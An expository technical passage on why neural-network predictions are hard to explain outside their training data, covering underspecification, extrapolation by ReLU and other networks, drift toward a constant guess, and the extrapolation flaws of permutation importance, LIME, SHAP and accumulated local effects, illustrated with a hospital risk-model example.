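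In an underspecified task, a sound model and an unsound one can score equally well, and models that differ only in their random seed fail in different ways. In other cases, the data itself produces the same fault in every model. The same paper cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in those photographs, so any model with the best possible score had to use it.

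To look for this, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing little except the seed. The table gives some of their results. BERT is a language model from 2018. The gender figures are correlations, across occupations, between how strongly a model linked an occupation with women and the share of US workers in that occupation who are women.

| Task | Models | Familiar test data | Stress test |
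|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| The same, with a larger network trained on far more images | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Scoring how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human scores from 0.87 to 0.90 | Gender correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 |
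| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Gender correlation from 0.26 to 0.51 |

Models' results on held-out data were a poor guide to their results on the stress tests. The researchers also built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genes, using data mostly from British people. All did about equally well on other British people, but their results on non-British people varied far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. Medical images gave weaker evidence. The results of ten models for diagnosing eye disease varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on those from familiar types. A similar test across skin types gave one suggestive result, which the researchers call exploratory.

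Models with similar average accuracy can also give different answers to individual inputs, and these differences matter most for explanation. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracy of the 50 ResNet models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet pairs of models disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, because the models were right only 26% of the time and could be wrong in many ways. Still, an answer that someone has to explain would often have been different with another seed.

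### Why this blocks explanation

In the toy version of the hospital's model, "the score equals the severity" is true of every adult, whatever the value of the untrained weight c. It fails for the child, whose score depends on c. An explanation inferred from familiar cases can therefore fit many models that give different answers in unfamiliar cases, and you can't tell those models apart by checking more familiar cases.

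Models can agree on familiar inputs for different reasons. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models together, with a penalty that pushed them to respond to different changes in each training example. Three of their models for answering questions about images gave identical answers on most of the training and held-out data while relying on different visual features, so a correct explanation of one would have been false of the other two. The experiment shows that models like these can fit the same data, but not how often ordinary training, which has no such penalty, produces them.

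D'Amour and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary practice, using 15 models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The models differed in their random seed and in the type of one internal component, but had similar held-out scores. Doctors had asked whether such a model relies on the patient's physiology or on hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff order blood tests. The researchers concluded that the training procedure does not determine the answer, so each trained model has to be examined separately.

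A particular trained network can still be explained despite underspecification. Its weights are fixed, and anyone who can read them can work out how c changed the child's score. But they can't give a reason for c from medicine or the records. "The seed happened to make this weight negative" would be a faithful explanation, even if a doctor could do little with it.

### The sine curve and its polynomial

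Even a curve with one input can leave the continuation open. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of sin(x) is

T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

Between −π and π, the polynomial differs from the sine by less than 0.01. At 3π/2, the sine is −1 and the polynomial is −0.44. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always output 0 would score 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training interval and 155.9% outside it. They then trained the same kind of network on a polynomial. Outside the interval, this second network's error was 154.3% measured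 against the sine and 100.5% measured against the polynomial. The two networks therefore behaved similarly outside the interval, and neither followed the sine or the polynomial there. Concluding from the first network's fit between −π and π that it had learned a sine would have been wrong outside that interval.

The same paper proves a limit on what the training interval can reveal when measurements are noisy. Suppose one of two processes produced the data. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of measurements. Any method for choosing between the processes has a success rate for each, and the lower of the two rates is at most

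Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the sine and its polynomial, with inputs spread evenly over the interval, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, not much better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% would take about 51,000 measurements. Held-out tests are subject to the same limit, because they use data from the same interval.

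The limit disappears without noise, so, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge, it does not apply to their own sine experiment. Choosing how to represent the input was still difficult in practice. They had a program choose among four representations, including the correct one, by repeatedly splitting the training data, and it chose correctly in 81% of 300 trials. When it instead compared them on a narrow strip just outside the training interval, it chose correctly every time. The hospital could do something similar with patients just under 18, if it had their records.

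### Changing the coordinates

Someone who already knows that the curve repeats can avoid this problem by building that knowledge into the inputs. Aguilar and colleagues gave the same network (sin x, cos x) instead of x. Inputs of 0 and 2π then both become (0, 1), and every point between π and 3π lands on the circle that the training points already cover. The error outside the interval fell from 155.9% to 0.3%.

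The researchers built in the assumption that the pattern repeats; it did not come from the data. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with the new coordinates would have been 99.8% wrong. An explanation of the network's answer at 2π therefore has to mention this assumption.

Giving a network the correct coordinates does not always make it accurate outside its training data. In another experiment, models learned to predict how long a planet takes to orbit its star from its distance and the star's mass. They were trained on 1,881 planets orbiting within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested on 481 farther out. A network given the raw numbers had an error of 79.0%. Taking logarithms makes the relationship linear (Kepler's third law), and ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an error of only 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms still had an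 error of 60.9%, because nothing in it favoured a linear relationship.

A nearly correct assumption can be hard to catch. On an artificial repeating pattern, coordinates whose frequency was off by 10% gave a smaller error than exact coordinates on familiar inputs (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about 30 times as large on unfamiliar ones. When the inputs interacted, correcting only some of them gave worse results than correcting none.

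The paper's medical example is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about assumptions than it seems. A tumour-detection network had an AUC-ROC of 0.998 on tissue slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 0.754 on slides from a new hospital that used different staining. Re-rendering every slide in one standard set of dye colours, using the physics of how dyes absorb light, raised the new hospital's score to 0.984. Simply rescaling each image's colour channels raised it to 0.987, so the improvement did not require the physics.

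### How networks continue past their data

The outermost of a ReLU network's flat facets extend forever. Any straight path out of the data must therefore end on a single facet, along which the output changes at a constant rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this can happen very soon after the data end. Let v be a direction from the origin (the input whose values are all zero) and let t be the distance travelled along it. They proved that, as t grows,

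f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h,

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The slope's departure from β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers extremely wide networks with one hidden layer that learn in tiny steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

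*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. That line gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 51 instead of 100 at x = 10. An explanation of the answer at 10 should refer to the trend near 3, since the network has no other information about what happens beyond 3.

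Networks with other activation functions behave differently outside the training data. With sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, the prediction flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, the predictions of 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit on both sides. A GELU unit levels off at one end only, but each of these networks contained some units that level off on one side and some that level off on the other, so some units were still growing on either side.

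Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true relationship is also a straight line, provided the training data cover every direction. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input had the same value in every training example. The hospital's child box is such an input. Even if childhood simply added a fixed amount to the risk, a network trained on adults could not learn that amount from its data.

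### Confidence far from the data

In a classifier, the straight lines can push the predicted probability of a class toward 100% as the input moves farther from the training data, even though nothing along the path provides more evidence for that class. Suppose that, at distance t along some path, the score of one class is growing as 0.3t and the score of the other as 0.1t. The softmax function turns the difference of 0.2t into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2t)) for the leading class, which is 55% at t = 1, 88% at t = 10, and 99.995% at t = 50.

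Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers drives a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class towards 1. The result requires only that no two class scores have exactly the same slopes within a facet, which is almost always true of a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a standard way to lower confidence, only means that the input must be multiplied by a larger number to reach the same confidence.

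The effect depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to particular training points. Far from the data, all the units output values near zero, so the class scores become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

How much the theorem matters depends on how large the input values can get. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. A hospital form may have no such limits. If a nurse enters a weight in grams instead of kilograms, a 70-kilogram patient is recorded as weighing 70,000 kilograms, and a ReLU classifier may become nearly certain of its diagnosis because of that error alone.

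### Drifting to a constant guess

Deep networks with many inputs often do the opposite, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move towards one fixed value, close to what they call the optimal constant solution:

f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the training labels and L is the error measure used in training. This is the best guess for someone who never looks at the input. With squared error, it is the average label. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

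The researchers tested eight datasets, with three error measures and several kinds of network.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome (product pictures) | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 (living things) | Other subtypes of the same classes |
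| BREEDS non-living-26 (objects) | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels (skin images) | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace (faces, labelled with ages) | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell each test set from the training data. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the closer the model's predictions were to the constant guess. The Amazon result is weaker because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the predictions closer to the constant guess even without drift.

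Some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted uncertainty grew, as expected if the networks were falling back on a constant guess. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

The proposed explanation is that training shapes a layer's weights to respond to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −2) and a bias of 0.1 outputs 2.1 when its incoming activations are (1, 0). Activations of (0.71, 0.71) are equally strong overall, but the neuron outputs only the bias, 0.1, because their weighted sum is zero. Kang and colleagues found that in the later layers of the networks, the weighted sum shrank as inputs became less familiar, and that this reduction accumulated from layer to layer.

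The output that remains comes from the biases alone. The researchers computed it by setting the activations at a late layer to zero. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the result was close to the constant guess. Their theory only partly supports this. In a simplified network, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between classes, so it matches the constant guess if those labels are typical of the whole training set.

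The researchers also report exceptions. In a digit classifier, images deliberately altered to cause errors produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and predictions farther from the constant guess. The age-prediction network's outputs moved towards the constant guess when faces were blurred, but adding noise to the faces moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. If so, the noise moved the input towards a pattern that the weights responded to strongly.

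### Which behaviour to expect

The results on growth and drift mostly concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu, Hein and their colleagues make an input increasingly large, while the images in the drift experiments stay within the normal range of brightness but differ in what they show. The neuron with weights (2, −2) can show both growth and drift. Activations of (100, 0) give 200.1, almost all of it from the input, while (0.71, 0.71) gives 0.1, which is the bias alone.

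The network's design also affects its predictions outside the training data. Most language models use some form of layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Activations of (1, 3) and (100, 300) both become (−1, 1), so most of the effect of their size disappears. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a finite bound for every input. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. The bound may be very loose, and an output within it need not be correct or close to the constant guess.

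Rocha and colleagues expect unlimited growth in networks that predict a number from a few inputs without normalisation. They attribute the drift to normalisation, high-dimensional inputs and the softmax, which cannot produce a probability above 1. The softmax argument is incomplete, because Hein's classifiers end up at a probability of 1. Normalisation can't be the whole cause either, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks with and without it. High-dimensional inputs and the mismatch with the weights are therefore the better-supported reasons.

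A formula that Pedro Domingos derived in 2020 helps to connect the drift with underspecification. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the randomised training methods in common use, though only for smooth activation functions. In its original form it is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) · eₙ(t) dt.

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, and eₙ(t) is the slope of the error on training example n at moment t of training. Kₜ(x, xₙ) measures how much a parameter change that moves the output for xₙ also moves the output for x. A trained network's output is thus its untrained output plus a correction from every training example, and an example counts for more if the same parameters affect its output and the output for x.

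The toy model's weight c stays random because no adult's score depends on it. An output bias, by contrast, shifts every output equally, so training on the adults' records would also push the child's prediction towards the average label. When an input has little else in common with the training data, its prediction combines a random part with this push towards the average. The prediction depends on the seed if the random part is large, and is close to the average label if it is small.

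### When the input hardly mattered

Suppose that 10% of the adults in the hospital's records died. The constant guess is then 10%, which is also the risk the model gave the four-year-old. In the toy model, ticking the child box produced that figure. In a deep network, it might arise only because her record produced a weak response, so the biases largely determined the output. The network would then have answered 10% because adults in the records died at that rate, and any explanation that mentioned her breathing or her age would be unfaithful. Rocha and colleagues consider this kind of failure more dangerous in one respect than an absurd prediction, because a plausible, middling number arouses less suspicion.

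A score of 10% does not distinguish these cases, because many ordinary adults will get the same score for good reasons. The hospital could enter other unfamiliar records, very different from the child's, and see whether they also score near 10%. With access to the network's internals, it could check whether her record produces unusually small activations in the later layers, and whether setting them to zero changes the score. If the score barely changes, the details of her record mattered little, except that they produced a weaker response than an ordinary adult's record would have.

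The constant guess can also look like caution. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each answer. The reward was 1 for the correct class out of ten, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. If the network ignores the image, naming any class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best constant choice. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never a correct answer in training, kept naming classes.

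Language models have a similar default, but it comes from the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to the questions that the original model handled badly was B half the time and C the other half. On new questions of that kind, the fine-tuned model's answers moved towards the same split, whatever the question. When the correct answers to the badly handled training questions were instead spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers to unfamiliar questions spread out evenly too. The study measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model did, so the measure may partly reflect difficulty.

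The same researchers changed the default by changing the rewards. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. The researchers also fine-tuned models to reply "I don't know" to some trivia questions. When the training data paired these replies with unfamiliar questions, the model gave them mostly to unfamiliar questions. When the same number of replies was assigned at random, it gave them about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar ones.

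A fine-tuned model may answer B to an unfamiliar question because B is its default answer. The examples used in fine-tuning determine that default, and the question may determine only that the model falls back on it, so examining the question alone may not explain why the model answered B.

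## Feature scores computed by altering the input

Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP test whether part of an input mattered by changing that part and checking whether the model's output changes. They require only the model's outputs, not its weights, so outsiders can use them. Their weakness is that many of the altered inputs could never occur, such as a 25-year-old who has smoked for forty years. The model's outputs for these are no better grounded than its outputs for other inputs outside the training data.

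### Permutation importance

Permutation importance scores a feature by how much worse the model predicts when someone scrambles that feature's values. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. To score breathing rate, the hospital takes records with known outcomes and measures the model's error. It then shuffles the column of breathing rates, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures the error again. The importance of feature j is the increase:

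VI_j = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ^(π,j))) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

Here xᵢ is the record of patient i, yᵢ is the outcome, L is the error measure, and xᵢ^(π,j) is the same record with the shuffled value of feature j. The resulting score describes the model's behaviour over a set of records and does not explain individual predictions.

Each shuffled value comes from the data, but its combination with the other features may be impossible. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes telescope data in which one feature, the density of an image, is calculated from the image's size, width and length. Shuffling the density column produces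 records whose density doesn't match the other three values.

### LIME

LIME explains a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many altered copies, each of which keeps a random selection of the parts. In a text it deletes the other words, and in a photograph it turns the other patches grey. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original:

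minimise over w: Σ_z exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) · [ f(z) − w · z′ ]² + Ω(w).

In this formula, x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each part the copy keeps and a 0 for each part it lacks. D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Ω rules out formulas that use more than a chosen number of parts. The fitted weights w are the explanation.

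LIME can reveal that a prediction depends on an irrelevant feature when the input resembles the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one post gave high weight to the word "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

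The published version of LIME for images tests the model on copies of a photograph with some patches greyed out. It chooses the number of patches to keep at random, so roughly half of the copies are more than half grey. The formula gives these copies less weight, but even a copy with one grey patch, which counts as close to the original, is unlike almost every photograph in the training data. Hooker and Mentch nevertheless count LIME among the local methods that do not suffer from extrapolation, reasoning that it uses only the model's behaviour close to a real input. This would be right if the program changed a few measurements by small, realistic amounts.

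### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also explains one prediction. It uses Shapley values, the rule from game theory that divides a total among the members of a team. Imagine revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time and recording how much the output moves as each one arrives. The movement depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

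φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain feature i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and v(S) is the output when the model is given only the features in S. The scores add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. An impossibility theorem about what feature scores can reveal also uses this property. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so programs usually sample some and estimate the scores by regression.

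A network cannot run with inputs missing, so something has to fill the gaps before anyone can compute v(S). The standard method copies the missing values from other records, chosen at random:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′_rest) over random records X′.

When some of a patient's values are replaced with copied ones, the copies are chosen without regard to the values the patient keeps. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the result with handwritten digits. Keeping some pixels of one digit and taking the rest from others produces a jumble that nobody would write. Most such combinations fall outside the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie.

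### The ten-feature simulation

To find out how much impossible inputs distort the scores, Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features and a little noise:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε.

Each feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1. Since the features share one scale, a larger weight means greater importance. The first five should tie, x₆ should come last, and x₉ and x₁₀ should come out on top. On 2,000 simulated records, the researchers trained a random forest, a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and a linear regression. They ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. (The text of the paper gives the number of repetitions as 50, and a caption gives it as 10.)

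When all ten features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the right order, including the ties. The researchers then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9 and left the formula alone. Forests and networks now ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still had the right order. Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected importance of a feature in a least-squares linear model is

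2β_j² Σᵢ (x_ij − x̄_j)²,

where β_j is the feature's fitted weight and x̄_j its average. No other feature appears in this expression, so correlation cannot change it. The linear model was safe for a reason that will not always hold. It continues in a straight line beyond the data, and in this simulation the truth was a straight line too.

More data removed the inflation when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In further simulations, x₁ and x₂ had weights of 0.8, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.9, and the number of records ranged from 100 to 5,000. With a strong correlation, the average rank of x₁ and x₂ (counting up from the least important) fell as the records increased, but never below 5. It should have been 4, because the two features tie with x₈ for third, fourth and fifth place.

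### How an irrelevant feature gains importance

Hooker and Mentch traced the inflation in a case with only two features. The outcome was x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and x₂ had no effect. The two features again had a correlation of 0.9. They trained a random forest on 200 records and repeated this 100 times. Shuffling x₂ should have barely changed the forests' accuracy, but it made their predictions worse, so x₂ appeared to matter.

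The reason is how trees extrapolate. A decision tree splits the records into groups, using one feature at each split, and predicts the average outcome of the group in which a new record lands. Since x₁ and x₂ nearly always agree, splitting on x₂ separates low outcomes from high ones almost as well as splitting on x₁, so some trees use x₂. Suppose a record has 0.1 on both features and the shuffle changes its x₂ to 0.9. The right prediction is still 0.1, but no training record is close to the altered one, so each tree groups it with records that are unlike it. Trees that rely on x₁ group it with the low records and predict about 0.1, while trees that rely on x₂ group it with the high records and predict about 0.9. The forest averages these predictions, so its prediction falls in between, and the permutation formula counts the error as importance of x₂.

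Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of the same kind and found that the networks disagreed much more about inputs away from the records than about inputs among them. This underspecification can affect explanations of even ordinary records, because the feature scores depend on predictions for altered inputs, which may lie away from the data.

The choice of method also affected how important temperature appeared in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. The usual permutation score indicated that a random forest relied heavily on temperature, which varies with the month. When the researchers shuffled temperature and trained a new forest on the shuffled data, accuracy barely fell and temperature ranked as quite unimportant.

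### Random or realistic replacement

Frye and colleagues want to stop asking the model about impossible inputs. They fill in the missing features with values that are realistic given the ones the model already has:

v(S) = average of f(X′) over records X′ that match the patient on S.

Realistic replacement fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. If the only known feature is that a patient has smoked for forty years, the filled-in age is that of someone who could have done so. The main argument for this method is that random replacement splices together values from different records, and nobody controls what a network does on such inputs, so scores based on them are unreliable. Random replacement also produced scores that make no sense. For a network that predicted the age of abalone (a shellfish) from closely related lengths and weights, one measurement's average score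 was strongly negative, as though it made the model less accurate. Under realistic replacement, the average scores stayed positive.

Opponents of realistic replacement reply that it no longer measures only what a feature does inside the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) sets out this argument and credits it to Dominik Janzing and colleagues. Isolating a feature's effect requires setting that input by hand and leaving the others alone. Changing a number on a form does not change the patient, whereas observing that number in a real patient also provides information about her other measurements. With realistic replacement, that information affects the score.

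Both positions have drawbacks, which an example with two correlated measurements can show. Let x₁ be breathing rate and x₂ lack of oxygen, each with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example of the distance score. Suppose the model's output is x₁, so it ignores lack of oxygen. A patient has a value of 2 on both measurements, so her prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 2 between the two measurements.

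| | Random replacement | Realistic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the model knows neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output when it knows breathing rate only | 2 | 2 |
| Output when it knows lack of oxygen only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Output when it knows both | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for breathing rate** | 2 | 1.1 |
| **Score for lack of oxygen** | 0 | 0.9 |

The 1.8 is the breathing rate expected in a patient with a lack of oxygen of 2. Realistic replacement therefore gives nearly half the credit to oxygen, a measurement the model never uses. This is unfaithful to what the model computes, because changing the oxygen value would not change the output.

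Random replacement gets this case right only because the model equals x₁ everywhere, and training cannot guarantee that. Suppose the network actually computes

x₁ + c · ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 2).

The extra term is zero for all but about four patients in a million, so the data provide almost no information about c. To work out what lack of oxygen contributes on its own, random replacement combines the patient's value of 2 with other patients' breathing rates. Half of those rates are below average, and each of these switches the neuron on, so lack of oxygen gets a score of about 0.2c. The networks with c = 5 and c = −5 give the same answer for this patient and nearly all others, but their scores differ. With c = 5, each measurement scores 1. With c = −5, breathing rate scores 3 and lack of oxygen scores −1.

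Realistic replacement would give scores of 1.1 and 0.9 for both networks. Frye and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because models that behave identically on realistic data get identical explanations. It is also a drawback when explaining predictions on unfamiliar inputs, because c would determine the prediction for a patient with slow breathing and too little oxygen.

The two rules measure different things, and another experiment by Frye and colleagues shows what theirs measures. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no facts about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those facts and computed how much accuracy each fact added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's realistic scores. Realistic scores thus measure how much information a feature carries about the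 outcome, at least when the model is good. Someone who wants to know which inputs a particular model uses needs the other rule, along with some assurance about the model's behaviour on the splices.

Confusing the two questions can make a sound method look inaccurate. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) built artificial movement data for which they could compute the correct scores under either rule. They measured error as 1 minus the correlation between estimated and correct scores. On one dataset, where the averages were zero, filling gaps with zeros had an error of 0.00 against the correct scores for its own rule and 0.25 against those for the realistic rule.

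### Realistic values have to come from somewhere

Realistic replacement also needs a model of which values occur together, and as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, that distribution is usually unknown. Frye and colleagues trained a generator to fill in the missing values and, as an alternative, a second network to predict the averages v(S) directly. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that the second network is harder to train than the model it helps to explain. They also point out that the generator can change features it was supposed to keep.

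Papillon and colleagues measured how much the generator's quality matters by scoring time windows of movement sequences on three datasets without a repeating rhythm. Random replacement had errors of 0.36, 0.41 and 0.28. One learned generator reduced these to 0.12, 0.16 and 0.10. A second, with a different design, had errors of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.29, so it was no better overall than random replacement despite the extra work. They advise training a generator only if it can reconstruct hidden features well, and otherwise using random replacement and accepting what its scores measure.

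A realistic replacement can still be a poor comparison. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives an example from a text classifier, using four phrases that are all ordinary English. The probability of one class was 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief" and 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief", so the word "plot" seems to lower it by 0.48. Replacing "plot" with "script" in "plot is fun but vague" changes the probability by only 0.11.

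Readers may not notice problems with these scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, found that realistic replacement significantly raised analysts' confidence without improving accuracy. Someone who controls a model can also manipulate the scores to mislead an auditor, and Yeh and colleagues found that neither replacement rule prevents this.

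### Shuffling among similar patients

Conditional permutation is a version of permutation importance that uses realistic replacements. In the form Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008, the hospital would shuffle breathing rates only among patients with similar oxygen levels. Another form predicts each patient's breathing rate from her other measurements, shuffles the prediction errors among patients, and adds them back to the predictions. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that this second form assumes the errors are independent of the other measurements, which is true for data with a joint bell-curve distribution but not in general. The software described in *xplainfi* (2026) can also match patients on only some measurements.

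The price is that correlated features lose most of their importance. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work this out for a linear model whose features have a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary score of a feature with weight β is 2β². If its correlation with one other feature is ρ, the conditional score is

2β²(1 − ρ²).

Breathing rates barely differ among patients with the same oxygen level, so shuffling them within such a group changes little. At a correlation of 0.9, the score falls from 2β² to 0.38β², where β is the feature's weight. An independent feature with half that weight would score 0.5β² and rank higher. Zhu and Apley also note that when a feature is correlated with many others, few patients match on all of them, so the groups have to be broad and some of the extrapolation returns.

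Hooker and Mentch still recommend conditional permutation, or training a new model after removing or shuffling the feature. In their ten-feature simulation, these alternatives all ranked the features in much the same order and gave x₁ and x₂ lower scores. Retraining avoids impossible inputs, but it shows how well a different model could do without breathing rate, while the hospital wants to know how its existing model uses that feature.

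*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a permutation score, and also compares ordinary and conditional scores. A large gap between the two scores does not by itself prove inflation. In Zhu and Apley's linear model, the ordinary score is 2β² and the conditional score is 0.38β², even though the model's predictions on the impossible records are correct.

### Accumulated local effects

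The method of accumulated local effects (ALE) avoids impossible records by moving each one only a short way. To see how the model uses breathing rate, the hospital divides the observed range into intervals with about equal numbers of patients. It takes the patients in one interval and computes the model's output for each of them twice, once with the breathing rate at the top of the interval and once at the bottom, leaving everything else as it was. It averages the differences, does the same for every interval, and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value x:

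ALE_j(x) = Σ_{k ≤ k(x)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [ f(z_k, xᵢ,rest) − f(z_{k−1}, xᵢ,rest) ].

Interval k runs from z_{k−1} to z_k and contains n_k patients, and k(x) is the interval that contains x. ALE changes a fast-breathing patient's breathing rate to a slightly different fast rate and keeps her low oxygen level, so the model never receives that oxygen level paired with a healthy person's breathing rate. If a feature's effect in the model's formula doesn't depend on the other features, ALE recovers that effect exactly, however correlated the features are.

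Zhu and Apley turn these ALE curves into importance scores and compare them with permutation and ordinary SHAP scores. In one test, they trained 100 networks on 200 records each. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and the two features, both between about 0 and 1, were almost equal in every record. The correct scores are 0.29 and 0.30. All three methods were right on average, but the average difference between the two features' scores was 0.05 for ALE, 0.14 for permutation and 0.13 for SHAP. In the worst cases, a single network's scores were 0.689 and 0.005 with SHAP, and 0.202 and 0.379 with ALE.

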